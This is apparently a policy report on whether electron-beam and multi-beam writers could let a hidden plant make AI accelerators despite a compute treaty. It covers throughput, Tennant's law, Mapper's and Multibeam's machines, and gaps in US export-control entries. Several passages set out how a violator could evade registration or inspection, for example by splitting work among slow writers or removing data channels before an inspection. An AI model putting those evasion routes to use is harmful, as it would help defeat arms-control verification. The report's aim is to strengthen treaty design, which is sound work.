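Mack's *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* derives the smallest workable number of events per spot. If a spot fails whenever it receives less than half the intended number, *N*, and failure must be a six-sigma event (about one spot in a billion), then *N* − 6√*N* must equal *N*/2, so *N* is 144.

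A failure rate of one in a billion would still be far too high for an accelerator. Each layer of an H100-size chip would have about 600 billion written squares of 20 nm, so about 600 would fail. A 50% yield over 20 layers requires each layer to leave 96.6% of chips unharmed. If every failure were fatal, that would take about 7.4 sigma, and *N* would be about 220. Counting each electron as one event, the dose would be roughly 9 µC/cm².

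So a violator who could accept rough edges might use a resist about eleven times as sensitive as the one in the example. On a machine like the JBX-A9, this would not speed up the finest layers, because the number of steps does not depend on the resist, and 850 trillion steps would still take 49 days.

### Tennant's law

In the mid-1990s Donald Tennant surveyed many lithography methods and found that the area a tool could pattern per second rose with the fifth power of its resolution:

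*area per second = k × R⁵*

Here *R* is the smallest feature, and *k* was about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. Tennant published the relation in "Limits of Conventional Lithography", a chapter of the book *Nanotechnology* (1999). Features half as wide take 32 times as long to write over the same area, and features a quarter as wide take about 1,000 times as long.

The law is empirical, but Mack offers a physical explanation for the exponent. Two of the five powers come from geometry, because halving the feature size quadruples the number of spots to write. The other three come from electron statistics. Each spot needs the same minimum number of events however small it is, but the volume of resist where they occur shrinks with the cube of the feature size, so at a fixed beam intensity they take proportionally longer to collect.

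At the 1995 value of *k*, a tool with 20 nm resolution would have taken about 160 years to cover a 300 mm wafer. The 49 days calculated for the JBX-A9 is less than a thousandth of that time, but it leaves out all delays and assumes that 70% of the wafer stays blank. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, concludes that *k* has never risen fast enough to make fine direct writing economical. The law did not limit optical scanners for decades because they print a whole field of features at once.

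Tennant's law also affects which chip a violator would choose to make. With scanners, older accelerators are the worse choice, because 16 nm-class V100s take about 2.5 times as many wafers as 7 nm-class A100s for the same computing power. But under Tennant's law, an electron writer would write the older chip's wider lines (about 32 nm instead of 20 nm) ten times as fast, so the plant would need only about a quarter as many machines. If the writer is already limited by how fast it can steer its beam, its speed rises only with the square of the line width, and the gain would roughly cancel the extra wafers.

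### How many writers the yardstick output takes

The yardstick output of 10,000 accelerators a year requires about 6,350 wafer-layers. At 59 hours per wafer-layer, that takes about 374,000 machine-hours, or 53 machines working 7,000 hours a year. At a beam current of 1 nA, the same work takes about 5,300 machines.

| Beam current (nA) | Theoretical spot (nm) | Writing time per layer | Writing time for 20 layers | Machines for 10,000 accelerators a year |
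|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 245 days | 13 years | 5,300 |
| 5 | 7 | 49 days | 2.7 years | 1,100 |
| 10 | 9 | 25 days | 16 months | 530 |
| 100 | 40 | 59 hours | 49 days | 53 |

The spot sizes are Minnesota's and the times follow from the formula, without any allowance for steering speed or delays.

The fourth column matters because a plant has to write a wafer's layers in order. More machines let it work on more wafers at once, but they don't finish any one wafer sooner. At 1 nA, even a fleet of 5,300 machines would deliver nothing for 13 years. The plant could shorten the wait by using small wafers with one chip each, which would each take about two months to write at 1 nA, but it would then need other equipment that can handle them.

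The 53-machine fleet is unrealistic because its lines would be too wide. At 100 nA, the JBX-A9 would have to space its steps about 22 nm apart to avoid overexposing the resist, so a line four steps wide would measure almost 90 nm. Even a 28 nm-class chip has lines of about 45 nm. For 7 nm-class wiring, 1,100 machines at 5 nA is a more realistic estimate, and they would still need better overlay than JEOL or Raith publishes. A violator willing to wait ten years for its 10,000 accelerators would need about 110 machines.

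A fleet of 53 machines would be much easier to hide than one of 1,100. A JBX-A9 occupies about 39 square metres and draws 5 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 5 kilowatts. Fifty-three would fit in 2,100 square metres and use less than 0.3 megawatts. Eleven hundred would fill 43,000 square metres and use 5.5 megawatts, before counting the rest of the plant. A building that large would attract attention, and so would the purchase of more than a thousand specialised machines.

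*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Xizhi a real step for Chinese research but judges electron-beam writing too slow to make chips in the volumes that advanced AI needs. The number of single-beam tools needed to reach even the modest yardstick output supports that judgement. Multi-beam machines need a separate calculation.

A single-beam writer patterns 0.017 wafer-layers per hour at a beam current of 100 nA and only 0.00017 at 1 nA, so a threshold of 0.3 wafer-layers per hour applied to each machine would leave the whole fleet unregistered.

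### What a resolution rule would catch

A rule based on resolution alone would list Xizhi and the university machines at Waterloo and Cornell but omit immersion scanners, which are more than a million times as fast as a single-beam writer running at 1 nA.

Resolution is a better guide to whether a writer can make templates. A nanoimprint master covers one field of 8.58 cm², about 1% of a wafer. At the same dose and coverage, a writer at 1 nA would finish one master in three days and a full set of 20 in two months. A single laboratory machine could therefore supply the masters for an imprint plant, while writing the same wafers directly would take a thousand or more machines. The masters would have to be accurate, because the stepper can correct only some of their placement errors, and an error of ±9 nm would probably be too large for a 7 nm-class chip. Still, exempting slow writers from registration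 would leave a possible source of templates unregistered.

A registry could not rely on foreign sales records to find these machines, because China makes its own. The Hangzhou Municipal Government says Xizhi was developed partly because Chinese institutes could not import advanced writers. Guo and colleagues describe another Chinese writer, the Pharos 310, a commercial machine from a Beijing company that draws features under 15 nm and already has several users. They also report that China still lags in high-voltage electron guns, precision columns and beam-steering electronics, and imports some key parts.

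CSIS warns that Chinese local governments and universities have strong incentives to exaggerate their progress, so a treaty body would want to check declared figures itself. The most useful figures to check for a single-beam writer are the beam current and the maximum stepping rate. An inspector could use them to calculate the shortest possible writing time for a reference job without watching the machine finish a wafer. At 1 nA, finishing a wafer would take eight months.

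## Multi-beam electron writers: Mapper's FLX-1200 and Multibeam's MBX-300

A plant would need about 1,100 single-beam writers to pattern 7 nm-class wiring at the yardstick output. A multi-beam machine can replace many of these writers, and several companies have built such machines to write on wafers. Mapper, in the Netherlands, split one electron source into 65,000 beams. Its FLX-1200 came close to the yardstick speed in 2017, but its overlay was too poor even for a 28 nm-class chip, and Mapper went bankrupt the next year. Multibeam, in California, puts about 18 small electron columns side by side. Its new MBX-300 is probably fast only on patterns that cover little of the wafer, but that could be enough for a plant that also has an optical scanner.

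### How Mapper split one source

In *How to save over $ 100 mln per year on lithography cost?*, Kampherbeek and Wieland (2009), two of Mapper's three founders, explain the design they developed. Electrons spread out from a single source, and a lens straightens their paths into one wide beam. A plate with 13,000 holes splits this into 13,000 narrow beams, each of which passes through its own hole in a chip called the blanker. When the electrode beside a hole is on, it bends the beam aside so that the plate below stops it. Otherwise, the beam continues through an opening in that plate. Small lenses focus the remaining beams on the wafer.

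Optical fibres carry the pattern data from a bank of computers to light detectors on the blanker chip, and the detectors' signals control the electrodes. Electrical cables could not have carried so much data over the tens of metres involved.

The beams form an array 26 mm wide, the width of one exposure field, and each beam covers a strip 2 micrometres wide. The wafer moves beneath the array while each beam sweeps back and forth across its strip, switching on and off. One pass writes a column of fields.

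Mapper largely avoided the blur that limits the current of a single-beam writer. Stegemann (2018) explains in *MAPPER*, a company presentation, that the beams never meet at a common point, so repulsion between electrons has little effect. Mapper later divided each of the 13,000 beams into 49, because no available source was bright enough to put the necessary current into 13,000 small spots. The full design had 649,740 of these finer beams, each carrying about 0.3 nA, for a total of 175 microamperes (µA). Their energy was 5 kiloelectronvolts, a twentieth of the energy Xizhi uses.

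Kampherbeek and Wieland expected each machine to pattern 10 wafers an hour, occupy about one square metre and cost roughly €5 million. A cluster of ten would have been about as expensive and as large as an optical scanner. A large plant making 22 nm-class chips would have needed 64 machines. A hidden plant would have needed only one, because 10 wafer-layers per hour is 11 times the yardstick speed. The plant would also have needed no masks, so inspectors could not have traced it through orders to mask makers.

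### What the FLX-1200 achieved

Mapper installed its first product, the FLX-1200, at CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble. The machine used about 65,000 beams, a tenth of the number in the full design, and was meant to process one wafer per hour. Pradelles, Reche and colleagues, in *Multiple e-beam direct write enters pre-production mode*, reported that it exposed a 300 mm wafer in an hour. But its blanker could then produce only a pattern fixed in advance, so the machine could not yet write a real circuit. Another test took less than an hour but filled only 3.5% of the wafer's area.

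By August 2017 the machine had a fully programmable blanker and took 85 minutes per wafer, or 0.7 wafer-layers per hour. Stegemann gives a similar figure, more than 450 wafers a month, compared with fewer than 25 for a single-beam writer. With 20 layers and 50% yield, that rate would be enough for about 7,700 H100-size accelerators a year.

The FLX-1200's patterns were not good enough for 28 nm-class chips. It printed dense lines 42 nm wide, about right for the wiring of such a chip, but their width varied by up to 8 nm. Its overlay was 25 nm in one test, and Mapper reported that calibrating the machine and matching it to the plant's other tools could reduce this to 15 nm. A 28 nm-class chip needs overlay of about 9 nm or less. By the rule that overlay should be no more than a fifth of the half-pitch, 15 nm suits lines about 75 nm wide, or roughly the 45 nm generation.

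Mapper designed the FLX-1200 for upgrades. Its source could already supply enough electrons for 10 wafers an hour, and the company planned to reach that speed by improving the optics in stages. Stegemann's roadmap extends to 5.2 million beams and more than 5,000 wafers a month for each unit, or about seven an hour. If a registry recorded only a tool's speed at delivery, that figure could be ten times too low a few years later.

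### The ceiling set by beam current

However many beams a writer has, it cannot expose a wafer faster than its total current supplies the charge that the resist needs. At a dose of 100 µC/cm² and 30% coverage, a 300 mm wafer takes about 21,200 microcoulombs (µC). To deliver that in an hour, the writer needs

*21,200 µC ÷ 3,600 s ≈ 5.9 µA*

or about 6 µA for each wafer-layer per hour. The yardstick speed of 0.9 takes 5.3 µA, and a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to 1.8 µA. JEOL's JBX-A9, with one beam, has at most 0.4 µA.

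This calculation assumes that the beams spend all their time on the areas that need exposing. But Mapper's beams swept the whole wafer at a steady speed, and the blanker stopped them over blank areas. The FLX-1200 therefore took the same time for any pattern, as Pradelles and colleagues found. A sweeping writer needs enough current to expose the entire wafer, which is about 20 µA for one wafer-layer per hour at the same dose. A tenth of Mapper's planned 175 µA is 17.5 µA, which would limit the FLX-1200 to about 0.9 wafer-layers per hour. Its actual speed of 0.7 fits this estimate, though Mapper may have used a different dose.

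Throughput depends heavily on the dose. In *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)*, Multibeam engineers Liu, Tran and colleagues choose 100 µC/cm² for 16 nm features and 20 µC/cm² for 45 nm features. Larger features need fewer electrons per unit of area to come out evenly. They also allow a lower beam energy, and slower electrons leave more of their energy in the resist. At these doses, a current of 6 µA could pattern one wafer an hour with 16 nm features or five with 45 nm features. A treaty's reference job would have to fix both the dose and the coverage before an inspector could calculate throughput from current.

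### The ceiling set by data rate

A writer with plenty of current can still be slow if its computers cannot switch the beams fast enough. Mapper's machine divided the pattern into square pixels and needed at least one bit of data for each. With pixels 3.5 nm across, a size suited to 22 nm-class chips, a 300 mm wafer has about 5.8 million billion of them. Writing one wafer an hour therefore takes at least 1.6 trillion bits per second, and ten wafers an hour takes 16 trillion. Mapper's full design had 13,260 groups of beams, each receiving 3.5 billion bits per second, for a total of 46 trillion, nearly three times the rate needed for ten wafers an hour.

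The computers also have to adjust the pattern during writing, because each beam is slightly out of position and the layer below may be distorted. For the 10-wafer machine, Mapper planned to recalculate 8 terabytes of data in four seconds with 1,560 programmable chips.

Finer patterns make the problem worse, since halving the pixel width quadruples the number of bits. Savari, an engineer at Texas A&M University, describes sending the data through many parallel channels and compressing it without losing detail. Both remedies add hardware close to the beams.

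An inspector could estimate the ceiling set by a machine's data rate by multiplying the number of data channels by the speed of each. On a 3.5 nm grid, a threshold of 0.3 wafer-layers per hour corresponds to roughly half a trillion bits per second. The lower of the two ceilings limits the machine's throughput, so an owner could keep a powerful writer below a threshold by leaving out some of its data channels until after the inspection.

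### Mapper's bankruptcy

Mapper went bankrupt on 28 December 2018, a week after asking for protection from its creditors. Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018) attributes the bankruptcy to an acute cash shortage. The company had about 270 staff and had struggled to raise money for years, and it finally failed when the Dutch government demanded repayment of its loans. Mapper's operations director said the company had received more than €400 million in investment, loans and subsidies. He insisted that the technology now worked and that the first test results from the machine in France were good.

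The published overlay results make that claim look generous, but Mapper's market had also shrunk. Van Gerven writes in *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper* that ASML decided around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough for mainstream chips. Mapper disputed this for years. As EUV scanners became practical, it began promoting its machine for writing a unique pattern on every chip for security applications. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, estimated demand for that at no more than one tool a year. Mask makers do use many-beam writers in production, so the basic idea works, but they can spend hours on a single mask.

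The security applications seem to have interested the Pentagon. According to van Gerven, it first tried to rescue Mapper through a contractor. After Mapper went bankrupt, the Pentagon urged the Dutch government to keep the technology away from rivals, because Mapper had approached possible investors from China. The government turned to ASML, which outbid the other interested companies. ASML (2019) announced that it would buy Mapper's intellectual property and offer jobs to its research and assembly staff.

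ASML did not continue with direct writing. Bits&Chips' *ASML's multi e-beam metrology tool delayed* reports that ASML wanted the engineers' expertise for inspection machines, which scan wafers with electron beams to find defects. ASML later installed a 25-beam inspection machine at a customer's plant and said it was up to 15 times as fast as single-beam inspection (ASML, 2022).

ASML did not get all of Mapper's assets. According to the technology site Habr, Mapper sold a Moscow plant for making microscopic mechanical devices to Rusnano, a Russian state-owned investor, a few months before the bankruptcy.

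The design also seems to have survived. In October 2025 the Texas company SecureFoundry introduced a writer with 65,000 beams that it said was "based on a proven architecture originally pioneered in Europe" (SecureFoundry, 2025). It did not name Mapper, but the FLX-1200 had the same number of beams. *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System* (Emanuel, Choi and colleagues), a summary from SecureFoundry and the University of Connecticut, cites only one earlier paper, which is about Mapper's machine.

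SecureFoundry's writer patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so at the same rate the writer would take 2.25 hours per layer, or 0.44 wafer-layers per hour. The company recommends the machine for chips between the 22 nm and 65 nm generations and suggests that AI chip designers use it to try out variations. It operates the machine only in secure American facilities, so a registry compiled from sales records might not include it. A treaty would have to require anyone who builds a tool for their own use to declare it.

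### Multibeam's small columns

Multibeam gives each beam its own column, with an electron source, lenses, deflectors and a detector, instead of splitting one source into thousands of beams. Many conventional columns focus the beam with magnets, which are too bulky to pack closely. Multibeam's columns use only electric fields, so they can stand about 30 mm apart. Each column has its own controller and writes its own area of the wafer as the wafer moves back and forth below.

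Liu and colleagues describe an array of 88 columns over a 300 mm wafer. At a typical 25 nA per column, the array delivers 2.2 µA, far less than Mapper planned. But the beams skip blank areas by jumping directly from one shape to the next, so sparse patterns take less time. Sparse patterns also take less data, since the controller sends about six bytes per shape rather than one bit per pixel. Each column needs about 400 megabytes per second, which ordinary solid-state drives can supply, so beam current limits this design's throughput more than data rate does.

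The machines that Multibeam sells have fewer columns. LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, gives a figure of about 18 per tool.

SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker, received the first production machine for its 200 mm plant in Minnesota (SkyWater, 2024). Reports of the machine's resolution differ. LaPedus gives 80 nm, while the 2024 Business Wire announcement refers to features smaller than 50 nm. Clarke, in *Multibeam brings back e-beam lithography, Skywater buys in*, notes that the company had disclosed neither the finest resolution nor the number of beams.

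On 23 July 2026 Multibeam (2026) announced the first Taiwanese order for its second-generation platform, the MBX. The MBX-300 is the version for 300 mm wafers. The buyer, National Tsing Hua University, expects its machine in 2027 and plans to use it mainly for advanced packaging, where the beams write dense connections between chips. The university had earlier worked with Mapper on a direct-writing programme, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SCREEN signs MoU with National Tsing Hua University*. Advanced packaging is also the MBX's most direct link to AI accelerators, because Multibeam is not aiming the machine at leading-edge processors or memory, according to LaPedus.

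| | First machine (2024) | MBX platform (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Finest features | 80 nm or under 50 nm, depending on the source | 30 nm isolated, 50 nm dense |
| Overlay | Not published | Under 30% of line width |
| Wafer sizes | 150, 200 and 300 mm | 150, 200 and 300 mm, and 310 mm panels |
| Writing chambers | Up to three | Up to two or three |
| Wafers per hour in each chamber | Not published | 1–2 typical, up to 25 for chip identity codes |

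Most of the MBX figures come from Multibeam's *Our Products*, which gives the maximum number of chambers as three in one place and two in another. With two chambers the machine takes up about 33 square metres, including space for servicing.

Its dense features are slightly too coarse for the wiring of a 28 nm-class chip, where lines are about 45 nm wide. The overlay figure is a percentage, so its value in nanometres depends on the line width. The error could be as large as 15 nm for 50 nm lines, which matches Mapper's better result, and up to 9 nm for 30 nm lines. A treaty with an overlay limit in nanometres would need to specify the line width at which the limit applied.

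### Ratios and absolute speeds

Multibeam published only comparisons with conventional writers for the first machine. Clarke quotes the company as saying throughput was more than 100 times greater. MacWilliams, Ceballos and colleagues (2023), also from Multibeam, gave a range of 10 to 100 times in most applications, and Multibeam's *MB Platform* advertises 10 to 1,000 times. SkyWater called the machine "orders of magnitude faster". Even in 2026, Multibeam's *MBX-300* refers to "production-relevant throughput levels" without giving a number.

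A registry cannot use these ratios because Multibeam does not identify the conventional writer it is comparing against or give that writer's current. A single-beam writer patterns 0.017 wafer-layers per hour at 100 nA and 0.00017 at 1 nA, so a machine 100 times as fast could pattern 1.7 or 0.017, depending on the baseline current. For the full range of 10 to 1,000 times, the result could be anywhere from 0.0017 to 17, which is far below a threshold of 0.3 at one end and far above it at the other.

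The MBX's 1–2 wafers an hour is more useful, but Multibeam does not specify the pattern or the dose. For the 2012 design, Liu and colleagues projected 7.65 wafers an hour using 88 columns with 5-kilovolt beams, the voltage that the MBX uses, to write 45 nm features over about 3% of the wafer. With 18 columns, the rate would be about 1.9 wafers an hour. This is within the MBX's range, which suggests that its typical speed also refers to sparse patterns.

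If so, the machine would be much slower on the kind of pattern assumed for the yardstick. Liu and colleagues assumed 15 nA per column at this voltage. With that current, eighteen columns would expose about 0.23 wafer-layers per hour at 30% coverage and 20 µC/cm², and less than 0.05 at 100 µC/cm². Newer columns may carry more current, which would raise these figures in proportion.

The rate of 25 wafers an hour applies when the beams write only a small identity code on each chip. Multibeam could therefore truthfully rate the same chamber at 25 wafer-layers per hour, at 1.5 or, if its columns have not changed since 2012, at 0.05.

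### Letting a scanner print the lines

An electron-beam writer that is slow on full patterns can still be useful if it shares each layer with a scanner. In complementary lithography, the scanner prints long, evenly spaced lines and the plant multiplies them by self-aligned patterning. An electron beam then cuts the lines into separate wires. Yan Borodovsky of Intel proposed this approach in 2010, and Multibeam originally designed its columns for it.

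A scanner can easily print regular lines, but the cuts in them are small and irregular. Liu and colleagues estimate that when the lines repeat every 40 nm, as in a 7 nm-class chip, an immersion scanner needs four exposures to cut them. An electron beam can make all the cuts in one step. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Inside Multi-Beam E-Beam Lithography*, Lam says the cuts add up to about 5% of the wafer's area. Liu and colleagues found about 3% in a sample circuit.

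If the writer patterns four cut layers on each wafer and scanners do the rest, the yardstick output still takes about 320 wafers a year, but the writer has to pattern only about 1,270 wafer-layers instead of 6,350. Over 7,000 operating hours, that requires 0.18 wafer-layers per hour rather than 0.9, so a tool five times slower is enough. The beam current can fall by more than a factor of five, because each layer also has less area to expose.

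| The writer's job | Area exposed | Speed needed (wafer-layers per hour) | Current if the beams skip blank areas (µA) | Current if they sweep the whole wafer (µA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 full layers | 30% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 18 |
| 4 cut layers | 5% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.6 |

These figures use a dose of 100 µC/cm² and leave out all delays.

At 0.7 wafer-layers per hour, the FLX-1200 would have been fast enough for almost four times the yardstick output, even though its sweeping beams saved no time from the small area of the cuts. Even single-beam writers start to look practical. At 5 nA, about 36 machines would be needed, down from 1,100 for 20 full layers. That number is optimistic, because a 7 nm-class cut layer at 5% coverage would have more than four trillion cuts per wafer, and the beam has to settle after most of its jumps. Every tenth of a microsecond of settling per cut adds five days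 to the eight days of writing.

Cuts also tolerate larger overlay errors than whole lines do. In Liu and colleagues' example, the lines and the gaps between them are 16 nm wide and each cut is 32 nm long, so it extends 8 nm beyond the line on both sides. The beam can therefore miss by up to 8 nm across the line and still cut the whole wire without touching the next one. In a 7 nm-class chip, with lines and gaps of 20 nm, a cut of the same proportions would allow an error of 10 nm. An error along the line also matters, because it moves the end of the wire and may expose the contact below, but Savari notes that designers allow some freedom in where they place cuts.

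Mapper's 15 nm exceeds even this margin. The MBX cannot make cuts as narrow as a 7 nm-class chip needs, but it comes close to meeting the requirements of the 14 nm class, which has lines about 32 nm wide. At that width, its overlay error would be just under 10 nm, against a margin of 16 nm across the line. However, its 30 nm resolution applies only to isolated features, and cuts often lie close together. Matching 10,000 H100s with 16 nm-class chips of an old design like the V100 would take about 1.4 wafer-layers per hour for the four cut layers, within the range Multibeam quotes for one chamber.

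A violator with an immersion scanner would have little reason to do this, because the scanner can make the cuts itself with extra exposures and still produce hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year. The combination would be more useful to a plant with only older, non-immersion scanners. By the usual resolution formula, a 193 nm scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.9 can print lines that repeat every 160 nm with *k* at a comfortable 0.37. Two rounds of self-aligned patterning would turn these into lines that repeat every 40 nm, the spacing of a 7 nm-class chip, and an electron writer could then cut them.

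No manufacturer seems to have made processors this way. The writer would need better overlay than Mapper achieved, and it would have to pattern more than four layers because the old scanner could not print the fine contact holes. But the American overlay rule does not cover scanners of this type. If a treaty copied that rule and exempted electron writers slower than 0.3 wafer-layers per hour, a plant could split the work among several slow writers and not have to register any of its patterning tools.

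## The American export-control entries for imprint and electron-beam tools

American export law already covers imprint and electron-beam tools, but the main entries for them have no speed criterion. One of these entries covers laboratory electron-beam writers that would need 13 years to pattern a single wafer of AI accelerators. The same control list has speed criteria for other equipment, such as etching and annealing machines, and treaty drafters could adapt some of those criteria.

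The wording below comes from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of the American regulations, as it stood on 12 August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the two overlay tests for imprint tools in a December 2024 rule. Later amendments dealt with other subjects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline for chip designers in April 2026, and its *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) relaxed the rules for drones in August.

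| Entry | Equipment | Test | Buyers who need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 | Imprint tools | Features of 45 nm or less | Most non-allied countries, including China |
| 3B001.f.5 | Imprint tools | Overlay better than 1.5 (no unit) | Anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country |
| 3B993.f.2 | Imprint tools | Overlay above 1.5 nm, up to 4.0 nm | Mainly particular plants |
| 3B001.f.4 | Direct-write tools | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay error below 27 nm | As for 3B001.f.2 |
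| 3B001.f.3 | Mask writers | Spot below 65 nm with placement error below 17 nm, or second-layer overlay error below 23 nm | As for 3B001.f.2 |
| 3B001.i | Imprint templates | Designed for certain controlled chips | As for 3B001.f.2 |
| 3B991.b.1.j | Other electron-beam systems | Any one of five design features | A few countries under anti-terrorism controls |

### Imprint tools: feature size and overlay

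Entry 3B001.f.2 covers any imprint equipment that can produce features of 45 nm or less. 45 nm is about half the line spacing of the densest wiring in a 28 nm-class chip. Besides nanoimprint steppers, the entry includes hot embossing tools, which press a heated stamp into plastic, and micro-contact printers, which work like a rubber stamp.

A tool can meet this test without being able to align one layer with another. A bench-top press that copies 40 nm grooves onto plastic qualifies, as do Canon's stepper and Prinano's PL-SR. One advantage for a treaty is that the wording doesn't mention wafers, so it should cover template-copying machines as well as wafer tools.

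The Bureau of Industry and Security gave brief and not entirely consistent reasons for the two overlay bands. It wrote that an imprint tool needs overlay better than 1.5 nm to make "advanced-node" chips, which for processors means roughly the 16/14 nm generation or finer, but then described tools between 1.5 and 4.0 nm as capable of making them too. As with scanners, the more lightly controlled band is for tools that older plants also use.

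The agency did not explain why it set the dividing line at 1.5 nm, but the limit for immersion scanners is the same. Imprint tools that print a fine layer in one step can make the same chips with looser overlay, which the earlier estimate put at about 3.5 nm for the 7 nm class. The stricter band may well contain no tools at present, since the best overlay reported for Canon's stepper is 1.8 nm.

The upper limit of 4.0 nm matches Canon's specification of 4 nm or better, perhaps by coincidence. This puts the only imprint stepper with published overlay figures in the milder band. An imprint tool with an overlay of 5 nm would be outside both bands and covered only by the 45 nm test, although it might be accurate enough for 14 nm-class chips.

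Because 3B001.f.2 already covers nearly every imprint tool that could make chips, the overlay bands matter mainly for machines made outside the United States. American rules extend to foreign equipment made with American technology or containing chips made with it. For tools in 3B001.f.5, this extension applies to sales to anyone in China. For the other imprint entries and for direct-write tools, it applies only when certain blacklisted companies take part in the deal.

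Exporters cannot easily know which tools a chip supplier used, so the agency treats a single chip inside a foreign machine as a warning sign that the rule for blacklisted companies applies. The exporter must then determine whether it does. This resembles the presumption suggested earlier for the PL-SR, under which a missing overlay figure would count against the owner. Both American rules largely exempt exports from a group of allied countries, including Japan, so whether Canon can ship a stepper to China depends mainly on Japanese law.

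### Gaps in the wording

The missing unit in 3B001.f.5 is probably harmless, because the agency's explanation gives the figure as 1.5 nm and the matching entry in 3B993 has its limits in nanometres. But the agency had still not corrected the text 20 months later, and the entry has other gaps that could change which tools it covers.

A tool with a rated overlay of exactly 1.5 nm is in neither 3B001.f.5, which covers overlay below 1.5 nm, nor 3B993.f.2, which covers overlay above 1.5 nm. The scanner entries don't have this gap because they put a tool at exactly 1.50 nm in the stricter band.

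The imprint entries also don't define overlay. The scanner entries specify that the same machine must print both layers, and the direct-write entry specifies the average error plus three standard deviations. Suppose an imprint tool's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.2 nm. Its overlay is 1.2 nm by one common measure, which puts it in the stricter band, and 3.6 nm by the other, which puts it in the milder band. Overlay also depends on whether the same machine prints both layers. Canon's single-machine and mix-and-match results, 2.1 and 3.4 nm, both fall in the milder band, but a better tool could have one result in each band.

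An older entry for optical machines, in 3B991, covers those whose machine-to-machine overlay is "no better than" 0.3 micrometres. Read literally, it leaves out the more accurate machines. A treaty body could catch mistakes like this by testing a draft rule on a dozen real machines before adopting it.

### Direct-write tools: a fine beam is enough

Entry 3B001.f.4 covers equipment designed to write directly on devices with a focused electron beam, if either its smallest beam is 15 nm or less or its overlay error is below 27 nm. JEOL's JBX-A9 and Raith's EBPG Plus easily meet the overlay test. Zhejiang University's Xizhi almost certainly meets the beam test, because it draws 8 nm lines. Mapper's FLX-1200, with an overlay error of 25 nm, would have met the overlay test.

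The entries could cover a tool too slow to finish one wafer of accelerators in a year. To finish a wafer with 20 critical layers in 7,000 hours, a writer has 350 hours for each layer. At the earlier dose and coverage, that takes a beam current of about 17 nA. The University of Minnesota's writer has a theoretical spot of 9 nm at 10 nA, so it could pass the 15 nm test at a current too low to finish the wafer in that time.

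An electron-beam writer forms its smallest spot at low current, so its minimum beam size doesn't indicate how fast it can write coarser patterns at high current. The FLX-1200 patterned 0.7 wafer-layers per hour, about 4,000 times the rate of a laboratory writer at 1 nA, but both fall under the same entry.

The overlay test covers even less capable tools. By the usual rule of thumb, an overlay error of 27 nm is acceptable for lines about 135 nm wide, three times as wide as those in a 28 nm-class chip. A tool that met only this test would be too inaccurate to make a modern accelerator, however fast it ran.

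Leaving out speed makes sense for export controls on military technology, because a defence laboratory may need only a few special chips. The Pentagon's interest in Mapper shows that low-volume writing can have security value. An AI treaty is concerned with thousands of accelerators, so copying this entry would make it register many research instruments that could never contribute to a violation by writing wafers.

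Some of these instruments, however, could write masters for imprint templates, which the American list covers separately. Entry 3B001.f.3 applies to equipment specially designed for mask making, and 3B001.i applies to templates for chips that fall under another entry, 3A001. But the list puts AI accelerators in their own entry, 3A090, so a template for an accelerator that met none of the tests in 3A001 would seem to fall outside 3B001.i. A treaty meant to track templates would need to name AI chips directly.

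Entry 3B001.f.4 also refers to "a" focused electron beam. It probably covers a machine with 65,000 beams, but replacing "a" with "one or more" would remove any doubt. The entry may also miss electron microscopes that laboratories have turned into writers by adding equipment to steer the beam. It covers tools designed for direct writing but doesn't mention tools modified for it, whereas 3B991.b.1.j mentions both.

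### Speed tests written for other equipment

Entry 3B993.f.3 covers any product designed or modified to raise a controlled scanner's wafers per hour by more than 1%, "averaged over any time interval". Related entries cover software and technical know-how that do the same. The wording about time is useful because it covers both a faster stage, which increases output in every hour of operation, and a more reliable part, which increases it only over months, by reducing repairs.

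A 1% gain matters more on a faster machine. A scanner that patterns 275 wafer-layers per hour would gain 2.75, about three times the yardstick speed. Canon's four-station cluster, at 90, would gain 0.9, exactly the yardstick speed. Even doubling the speed of a single-beam writer, at 0.017, would make little difference. Because the machines differ so much, a treaty would do better to require a new declaration whenever an upgrade added a fixed amount, such as 0.3 wafer-layers per hour. Mapper's plan to take its machine from about one wafer an hour to ten would have triggered that requirement many times over.

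The American clause does not apply to imprint or direct-write tools. A kit that doubled the speed of Canon's stepper might still need a licence as a specially designed accessory, but not because it increased the speed.

A maker can also sell a fast machine with some of its speed locked. The December 2024 rule applies the same controls to software keys as to the equipment they let an owner use. But keys that unlock dormant features on a working machine remain under older policies, which vary by type of product. A treaty with a speed threshold would therefore have to rate each tool with all its features unlocked.

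The note to entry 3B994 instead limits the entry to equipment designed for volume production. Its examples are machines that accept a standard wafer carrier, such as a sealed box in which robots move wafers of 200 mm or larger around the plant, and machines that connect to an automatic wafer-handling system. The entry covers ion implanters, which fire atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, and some measuring equipment.

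An inspector can see a carrier port at a glance, which makes the test attractive for imprint and electron-beam tools. A port is also good evidence that a tool is meant for production. But its absence is only weak evidence that a tool is harmless, because a small hidden plant could do without one. At the yardstick speed, a technician would load less than one wafer an hour, which is easy to do by hand. The plant could also use 150 mm wafers, which are smaller than the examples in the note. Each has room for about ten H100-size chips, so at 50% yield the plant would need 2,000 of these wafers to reach the yardstick output, instead of 320 large ones.

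Entry 3B903 uses the same feature in the opposite way, to exempt a tool. It covers electron microscopes that can image a whole chip in detail, including those built to recover its design, but not microscopes that accept a standard carrier. The regulators seem concerned here about copying, and so treat production machines as harmless.

Entry 3B991.b.1.j comes closest to a speed test for electron-beam writers. One of its five alternative features is a digital-to-analogue conversion rate above 3 MHz. The converters turn the design into the voltages that steer the beam, so their rate limits how many positions the beam can visit each second. At 3 million positions a second, a writer using 5 nm steps would take about nine years to write one dense layer, compared with at least 49 days for the JBX-A9.

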